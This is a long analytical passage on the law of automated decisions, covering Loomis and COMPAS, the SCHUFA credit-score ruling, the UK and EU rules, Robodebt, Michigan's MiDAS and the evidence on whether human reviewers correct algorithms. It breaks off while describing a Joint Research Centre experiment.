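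Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis that included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's risk-assessment tool. COMPAS compares a defendant's criminal file and interview answers with data on a group of similar people. It scores the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten, and Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis received two sentences totalling six years in prison and five years under supervision.

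Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He made three claims under the constitutional right to due process, which guarantees fair procedure:

1. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe kept its formula secret, so he could not check the score.
2. He had a right to an individual sentence, and COMPAS describes how groups behave.
3. COMPAS took his sex into account.

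The court rejected all three claims, and no justice dissented. On accuracy, it said that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report and argue that the scores were wrong. On the second claim, it accepted that a score which determined a sentence would raise due process problems, but thought that a score considered alongside other factors gives a judge more information about the individual. Because the formula was secret, the parties could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it.

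The court did limit what judges may do with the scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and give five warnings:

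- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
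- Northpointe developed the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Loomis's own sentence may not have met these limits, since the judge had named the score as a reason for ruling out probation. The court relied on the judge's statement at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. This is fairly weak evidence, because the judge said it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people don't always know what has influenced them. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. So a judge who follows a score without saying so may be safer from appeal than one who admits to looking at it.

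Two justices wrote separately about this weakness. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack distinguished *considering* a score, which the ruling permits, from *relying* on it, which she defined as depending on it and said would violate due process. This distinction helps in extreme cases, but a judge who chooses prison over probation because of the score has depended on it to some extent, even if she considered ten other things. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She added that the court didn't understand COMPAS, because the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect defendants' due process rights.

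### SCHUFA: a credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, with three exceptions. Such a decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, face further restrictions. Other articles entitle the person to meaningful information about the logic of the processing.

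In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide whether this covers a company that only supplies a score. A lender had refused to lend to a woman after receiving negative information about her from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked the bureau for her data and wanted it to erase entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose how it weighted the data and said that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she took the case to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

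The CJEU applied the three conditions in Article 22. First, it read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. Third, it concluded that the score had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

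The main argument for this reading was a gap in protection. Suppose that only Tolland's refusal counted as the decision. Fenwick could then say that it had decided nothing and owed Joan Pereira no account of its logic. Tolland might owe her one but be unable to give it, because a lender generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. By treating the score as a decision, the court put the duty on the company that has the information. (It dealt with what the explanation must contain in a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.)

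The ruling also affects whether the score is lawful. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. A bureau in Fenwick's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions. The exception at issue in SCHUFA's case was the second, national law, and the only law that might have met it was Paragraph 31 of Germany's data protection act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it did, since Paragraph 31 regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

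As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behave. Another bureau could argue that its customers behave differently. If Fenwick sells the same score to Tolland, which almost always follows it, and to a second lender that treats it as one factor among many, calculating the score is an automated decision in Tolland's case but perhaps not in the other lender's. Fenwick may not know how each lender uses the score. The ruling is also less clear about a bank that builds its own score, because the gap in protection arose from splitting the work between companies. Such a bank already has the information, so the argument would have to be about whether its loan officer really decides.

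### A loan officer who follows the score in 50, 90 or 99 per cent of cases

Suppose 1,000 applicants to Tolland score below 600 in a year. Lund sees every file and is free to lend. If he follows the score in 50 per cent of these cases, he refuses 500 people and lends to the other 500. At 90 per cent he lends to 100, and at 99 per cent to ten.

If a low score leads to refusal 99 per cent of the time, that is "almost all cases" under SCHUFA, and Fenwick's score would be an automated decision even though Lund signs every letter. At 50 per cent, it would be hard to say that the bank draws strongly on a low score. The result at 90 per cent is uncertain because the CJEU set no threshold, but its phrase "determining role" could be wide enough to include a score that leads to refusal that often.

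Overrides should be counted separately for low and high scores. If another 9,000 applicants score 600 or more and Lund approves them all, his overall agreement with the score is 95 per cent (9,500 of 10,000 cases) even when he overrides half of the refusals. A bank could also make the opposite mistake by presenting many overrides of high scores as proof that its officers think for themselves, although nobody with a low score ever gets a loan.

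Loomis is about criminal sentences and doesn't govern banks, but its reasoning can be applied to Lund. A court taking that approach would look at the reasons in one file, so how often Lund follows the score would hardly matter. He could refuse 99 per cent of low scorers and pass the test each time by noting that the applicant had also changed jobs recently. He could also override the score in half of all cases and still fail in Pereira's case if all he wrote was "580, too low". The Loomis and SCHUFA rules can therefore lead to opposite results for the same refusal. The SCHUFA rule is harder to evade with careful wording, while the Loomis approach at least considers what happened to the individual.

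A high rate of agreement with the score also doesn't show whether officers are using their own judgement. Wisconsin's corrections department told its staff to expect to disagree with its tool in about 10 per cent of cases, so it expected even conscientious officers to agree with it most of the time. If a credit score is good, a loan officer who studies each applicant's payslips and bank statements may independently reach the same result in 99 per cent of cases. Another may agree just as often by following the score without checking the evidence. Disagreement doesn't prove good judgement either. An officer who lends to half the low scorers because he likes their accents is making his own decisions, but for a bad reason.

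More useful evidence would show what the officer would have done with a different score. Tolland could test this in a training exercise by giving its officers the same 200 files, showing some officers a score of 580 and others 620. If they refuse 95 per cent of the files at 580 and 15 per cent at 620, the score is deciding most cases, whatever reasons the officers write down. If the figures are 60 and 50 per cent, the rest of the file matters much more. The result for a single file is weaker evidence about the officer, because any factor can decide a close case. But it matters to Pereira, because if Lund would have lent to her at 620 on the same documents, she lost the loan because of Fenwick's mistake.

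Most organisations won't have run such an experiment, so a court will usually have to rely on indirect evidence. It could ask whether Lund saw anything besides the score, whether he had the authority to lend and enough time to read the file, and whether he based his overrides on facts that the score leaves out. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, suggests where to start if this evidence is missing. It argues that a process is in effect automated if someone accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, and that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume automation by default. The paper says it offers no legal interpretation, but the presumption seems sensible because the deployer is the party that can collect the evidence to rebut it.

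### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

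The new Articles 22A to 22D largely remove the general prohibition. A company may now make a significant decision by machine alone, with two exceptions. It may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes, and it may use sensitive data only if it meets extra conditions. According to Freshfields, the change lets businesses rely more on their ordinary legitimate interests as a legal basis. The company must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, as calling this a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the rules do not apply retroactively.

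The act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare what does or doesn't count in particular cases. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the most detailed account so far. It says the reviewer should have authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the output, and act before the decision applies to the person. Designing the system, entering the data, or reviewing a case only when the customer complains isn't enough. Every case needs this review, so if an organisation only does spot checks, the unchecked cases are still solely automated.

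Lund's agreement rate would be relevant but inconclusive evidence under this test. If he properly examines all 1,000 low-scoring files, all 1,000 decisions have meaningful human involvement, even if he refuses 990. If he reads 500 and lets the others go out automatically, the decisions on the unread files do not have it. The ICO also advises organisations to record how the person was involved.

The draft is less helpful about fixed rules. Under the draft, a system makes no decision if it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Tolland could argue that its cut-off of 600 is such a rule, but this would probably fail because the outcome depends on Fenwick's evaluation of the applicant, and the ICO treats such evaluations as decisions. But a program that applies a fixed benefits formula to a claimant's declared income might fall outside the rules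 on automated decisions, even though a mistake in it could cost her just as much.

Police and intelligence services have their own rules on automated decisions. The police rules cover only decisions with adverse effects. A force can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore falls outside that definition if an official could have rejected it but never opened the file.

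The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO was still preparing the code in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026).

### Germany and the EU after SCHUFA

In February 2024, Germany's government responded to the ruling by proposing a bill to replace Paragraph 31 with a new provision on scoring. The bill would have authorised scores under Article 22 but barred bureaus from using certain data, including addresses and information from social networks. It lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early in 2025.

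The European Commission then proposed changing Article 22, as part of a data law package separate from the AI omnibus adopted in July 2026. The proposal would replace the prohibition with a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have removed the change.

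The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that Parliament is due to settle its own position in February, and that the institutions will then negotiate. The Commission's idea could still return in those talks. For now, Article 22 applies as the CJEU interpreted it.

### Arguments for looser and tighter rules

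People who want looser rules can point out that human judgement is often worse. The Wisconsin court defended risk scores this way, saying that questions such as how long to supervise an offender had often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice. A prohibition may also encourage companies to hire reviewers who simply sign off on decisions. If so, it would be better to permit automation openly and make decisions easier to challenge. But the old rule was less strict than some of its critics believed. Keystone Law remarks that businesses lobbied against it for some time, often without realising that automated decisions were already legal and needed human oversight only in some circumstances.

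The main objection is that a right of challenge helps only people who know about the decision and have the time and evidence to dispute it, while a prohibition also protects people who never complain. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's chamber of labour in Brussels, opposed the Commission's proposal and noted that the same package would reduce what companies must tell people about their data. That would make a right of challenge harder to use.

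Organisations already seem to struggle with the British test. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cites evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Reed Smith describes an ICO report on recruitment that found significant compliance gaps, including among employers that claimed to have human review.

*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) proposes much tighter limits. It would allow full automation only with models that people can interpret, and would not automate predictions about actions people can choose not to take, such as defaulting on a loan or reoffending. The first limit would allow a simple credit score. The second is harder to apply to lending, because Lund also has to predict whether Pereira will repay, and it isn't clear that his guess respects her freedom more than Fenwick's score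 does.

Another problem with both the EU and UK rules is that their special safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. If Lund examines Pereira's file carefully and still trusts the false entry, he is the one making Tolland's decision, and these articles give her no right to contest it with the bank. She would have had that right if the bank's software had refused her on its own. Under SCHUFA she could still turn to Fenwick if Tolland draws strongly on its scores. A better rule would give people the right to information and a challenge whenever a score plays a determining role in a significant decision, even if a person also reads the file.

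## When an official's power may be exercised by a computer

Tolland Bank needs no special permission to use software to refuse loans, but a public official has only the powers that a law gives her, and the law usually names who may use them. If a statute allows the head of a department to waive a debt, a waiver by anyone else can be void, however sensible it was. The head must use the power herself or delegate it to someone the law allows her to appoint. A program that waives or raises debts therefore needs a legal basis, even if it makes good decisions.

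### The Carltona principle

No minister could follow that rule literally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory, partly because a civil servant had made the decision and the minister had never considered it. The English Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, so a decision by an official in the department counts as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and also for giving an important matter to an official who is too junior.

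Lord Greene's reasoning only partly supports giving a program the same status as a civil servant. His point about workload applies well to computers, but his point about answerability applies less well. A minister can answer to Parliament for a program, but the program cannot explain a decision to the minister or refuse to sign something that looks wrong, as a civil servant can.

Another argument is that the program is a tool. An official who decides a claim and has a computer print the letter has not delegated the decision. If no official considers the claim, the argument requires that an official decided all the cases in advance by approving the program's rules. This is plausible for a fixed rule, such as a payment that the agency must make to any applicant over 18, but much less plausible where the law leaves the official a choice.

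### Why discretion is thought not to be automatable

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. When a law lets an official choose, or asks her to judge whether someone is "fit and proper", she must consider the merits of each case.
2. Considering the merits includes being ready to respond to facts and arguments that nobody foresaw.
3. A program applies criteria that somebody fixed beforehand.
4. So a program that decides alone will sometimes ignore something that the official had to consider.
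5. An official who lets this happen has unlawfully tied her own hands, which lawyers call fettering a discretion.

The first premise is well established, but it allows officials to follow policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords allowed a ministry to refuse investment grants for any item costing under £25, as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say. By the same reasoning, a program could apply a policy to ordinary cases if a person with authority considered the exceptions. The argument therefore rules out automating an entire discretionary decision but allows much of the work to be automated.

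The third premise describes rule-based programs better than newer ones. A language model can read a letter about circumstances that no programmer anticipated and may respond sensibly. But Parliament gave the power to the official, not the model. As programs get better at handling unusual cases, the objection depends less on what they can do and more on who has authority and who is accountable for the result, both of which Parliament can settle by legislation.

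The main reply is that fixed rules are often fairer than discretion. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) lists reasons why human decision-makers make mistakes, including complex and frequently amended laws, high staff turnover and work pressure. A well-designed program treats similar cases identically and leaves out irrelevant facts. If a tired officer refuses an applicant whom a colleague would have approved, the applicant has a real grievance that a fixed rule would prevent.

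The argument that computers make decisions more consistent is strong where entitlement depends on age, residence or income. But it is an argument for Parliament to openly replace a discretion with a rule, and an agency shouldn't get the same result by writing software. If the rule is wrong, the program also makes the same mistake in every case.

### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

A computer-generated letter from a government office may not be a decision. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich, offering to accept about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office later demanded more interest. It explained that an officer had typed details into a template for bulk letters, had not seen the finished letter and had never decided to give up the interest.

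In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter was only the outward expression. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to technology that reaches conclusions without human thought.

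Kerr's view seems better for accountability. If the majority's test applied generally, an agency could disown a favourable letter, and someone who received an unfavourable one might have no decision to appeal against. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score could itself be a decision. It is unclear whether Pintarich extends to systems that agencies build to reach results without anyone's involvement, since the officer in that case hadn't meant to produce the result.

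Australia's Parliament can avoid the problem by statute. Since 2001 a provision has allowed the Secretary who heads the social security department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of Acts that authorise automation. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises agencies on preparing bills, a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express authority. The bill must also nominate, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility, and the law usually treats the system's decision as that person's own.

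Treating a computer's decision as the Secretary's is a legal fiction, because the Secretary may never see any of the cases. But it gives the claimant a decision to appeal and a court someone to hold responsible. Agencies should seek advice before automating a judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt was an Australian programme for recovering supposed overpayments of social security. It began in 2015, and the government stopped using its central method in November 2019. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave only a total for the year. The system therefore divided the total by the number of fortnights and compared the average with what the person had declared.

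Suppose Ruth Dalby works for the first half of the year, earns A$26,000 and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no earnings. Under an invented but typical formula, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for each dollar she earns above A$200 in that fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
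|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not relevant, as she did not claim | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$400 |

The system calculates that Dalby owes 13 times A$400, or A$5,200, when she owes nothing. Her annual income in the tax record is correct to the dollar. The mistake comes from assuming that she earned it evenly over the year, which is true of people with a steady wage but not of those who move in and out of work, as people on unemployment benefit often do.

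Averaging can also make a debt too small. If Dalby had claimed while she was working and declared no earnings, she would have owed all 13 payments of A$600, or A$7,800, because at A$2,000 a fortnight she was entitled to nothing. The system would still have calculated A$5,200.

### The burden of proof and the missing checks

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records was a reason for an officer to investigate, if necessary by asking the employer for payroll records. Under the online system, the department wrote to ask the recipient to confirm or correct the income figures, sometimes for years long past. If she did not reply, or could not find her payslips, the system used the average. In effect she had to disprove the debt, although the law required the department to prove it. If Dalby had not replied, the department would still have had no evidence of what she earned in her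 twentieth fortnight.

The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the scheme's online phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). It had to repay or write off a total of A$1.751 billion, and Carney puts the overall figure at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025.

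### The legal warnings

In 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 gave no sign that the law would have to change. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and the department left it in draft.

Tribunal members reached the same conclusion case by case. By the count of Terry Carney, a scholar who was one of those members, about 210 first-level rulings went against Robodebt, and the government appealed none of them. First-level hearings and reasons were private, while an appeal would have led to a public ruling that could have undone the whole scheme. Officials also delayed making the final decisions that people needed before they could go to the tribunal, so the narrow legal meaning of "decision" helped to protect the scheme.

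The first court challenge to succeed was *Amato v Commonwealth*, in November 2019. The government conceded the case, and the Federal Court declared that Deanna Amato's debt was invalid because an average could not show that she owed anything. A class action followed. The judge who approved its settlement in 2021 called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation.

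The debts would have been unlawful even without automation. The Secretary already had power to use computer programs, and an officer who averaged Dalby's income by hand would have raised the same debt. But automation multiplied the error and removed the people who might have noticed that the average made no sense.

### Michigan's MiDAS

A similar system in Michigan also accused people of dishonesty. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find fraud by comparing employers' records with claims. In some cases it spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It then sent the person a short questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone reading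 the file. The penalty was up to four times the benefit, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency reviewed 22,427 of these automated fraud findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. A larger review, completed in 2017, found that the fraud finding was wrong in about 85 per cent of 40,195 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, and in 44 per cent of 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap between these rates doesn't measure the effect of human checking.

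In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for damages for taking their property without due process. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement later that year. The due process test was whether people had fair notice and a chance to respond before losing money. Applying that test to Robodebt would have exposed the problem earlier than examining who held the power to decide.

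### Germany's rule on automated administrative acts

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by machine only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion about what to do. The authority must also have no margin of assessment, meaning a judgement that courts largely leave to the authority. A fixed fee for a permit could qualify, but a decision about whether to close a restaurant could not, because it involves discretion.

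The rule is consistent with the argument about fettering, and it requires the legislature to decide which tasks to automate. However, it might not have prevented the Robodebt or MiDAS scandals. Calculating an overpayment involves no discretion, so Robodebt's arithmetic could have met the rule's condition. Whether someone lied is a question of fact that courts can fully examine, so findings like those MiDAS made might have met it too.

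Separate provisions govern German tax assessments and social benefits, and these do not expressly bar the automation of discretionary decisions. They let an authority automate a decision unless something about the case gives an official reason to handle it individually. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automated process would miss. For someone like Dalby, that duty would matter more than a bar on automating discretion, but only if she knew to report the periods she had worked.

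### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denied. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services, failed to act on information that exposed the scheme's illegality. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter.

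The NACC at first declined to investigate. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the NACC's inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The NACC (2026) published its findings on 11 March.

The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of another department who were preparing the Cabinet submission. In 2017, Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to see that the advice was misleading, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but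 finds two others corrupt*.

The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to it are not admissible in criminal proceedings. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) separately considered 16 people. In 2024 the APSC found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. Most had already left the public service, so the APSC could no longer fine or demote them.

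Forums identified individuals, but the corruption findings came six years after the government conceded in court, and they concerned lies about the scheme. Raising hundreds of thousands of debts without evidence was not in itself corrupt conduct. This is a weakness of relying on individual blame when a system goes wrong, since much of the harm can come from people who never asked whether the system was lawful.

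### Australian law since Robodebt

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and algorithms open to independent experts. It also recommended a body to audit automated decisions. In their joint statement on the corruption findings, *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek said that the government had accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

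Parliament has since replaced the tribunal with one that can publish social security rulings and refer systemic problems to ministers. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in significant automated decisions. Carney thinks the remedies for individuals have largely been repaired but are too slow for systems that make thousands of decisions a week. He estimates that only one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions reached the tribunal.

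The general framework still does not exist. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024, and the government promised again in July 2026 to develop it, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). The industry minister, quoted in The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*, wanted "always a person and responsibility in the chain of decision making". That description might cover both a Secretary who is responsible on paper for every output and an officer who reads each file. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), that would require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions.

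A 2022 amendment let officials choose whether to cancel the payments of jobseekers who missed certain requirements, but the computer system kept cancelling them automatically. This is almost a textbook case of fettered discretion. The department later paused the cancellations, and in December 2025 it promised that public servants would again take part in every decision to penalise a jobseeker.

The other system assesses older people for care at home. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* explains that its Integrated Assessment Tool uses a rules-based algorithm to place them in funding levels. Since November 2025, the trained assessors who visit them have been unable to override the result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. They could easily become a moral crumple zone, because families meet them and not the people who wrote the rules. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate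 human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that an industry body had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results.

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to a statement by one of the bill's sponsors (Australian Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). In October the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). At the end of November a Senate committee was still calling for legislation to let assessors override the tool (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026).

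## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Australian senators want aged-care assessors to be able to override their algorithm, presumably because they expect assessors to do so mostly when it is wrong. Lawmakers elsewhere expect much the same of loan officers, caseworkers and judges. Reviewers are supposed to notice bad recommendations, replace them with better decisions and leave the good ones alone. A reviewer can have enough authority over the outcome to pass the legal tests for meaningful involvement and still do this badly.

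### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer of a high-risk system, which it calls the provider, and the deployer, which uses the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control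 and asylum.

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system operates. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the existing financial rules on internal governance.

Neither article specifies how many of the system's errors a reviewer has to catch, or requires anyone to measure this. If these duties applied to Tolland Bank, it could train Peter Lund, authorise him to lend to people who score below 600 and warn him about automation bias. The bank would then have a good case that it had complied, even if it never checked whether he notices Fenwick's mistakes. Technical standards might eventually be more specific. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published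 one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

### Green's argument

The best-known case against relying on reviewers comes from Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector, 23 of them laws or bills. They include Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and a law in Washington State that allows some uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". By oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular output. His argument can be set out as follows:

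1. Governments allow algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees each decision.
2. This condition protects people only if the overseer can do what the policy expects, such as spotting mistaken or biased predictions.
3. The great majority of research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. So the condition gives little protection.
5. Agencies and vendors can still cite the overseer as a reason to adopt a faulty system, and can blame her when it fails.
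6. Oversight policies therefore legitimise faulty systems and shift blame away from the people who chose them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about the research, and psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives a reason to expect that claim to be true. The paper, which the EDPS quotes in its own paper on human oversight, points out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. A reviewer who has the same information as the system but is worse at using it has little chance of improving on the system's decisions.

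A defender of human oversight could reply that it also serves purposes other than correcting errors. An official who reads the file can consider an argument that nobody foresaw, and people may reasonably want that even if the error rate stays the same. Green's argument does not refute this, but he notes that policymakers who appeal to rights and dignity rarely cite evidence that oversight advances them. A reviewer who approves everything also doesn't give people's arguments the consideration they want.

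Another reply to Green is that an unreliable reviewer may still be better than none. If she catches a fifth of the errors and does no harm otherwise, some people are better off. To conclude that requiring human oversight gives little protection, Green needs evidence of the reviewer's overall effect, including the good recommendations she overrides. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Some of the laws he cites plainly allow a system only with human oversight, but it is hard to know which systems agencies would have rejected without it.

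### Evidence of automation bias

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give experts wrong advice. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the accuracy of both experienced readers and beginners. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations made their choices significantly less accurate when the system added an easily understood explanation.

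Reviewers may also fail to intervene when they are most needed. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is often a high rate of agreement between reviewers and the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its assessment in 95 per cent of cases. As with Lund's agreement rate, this figure doesn't show whether the officers deferred to the system unless researchers also know what the officers would have decided without it.

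### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

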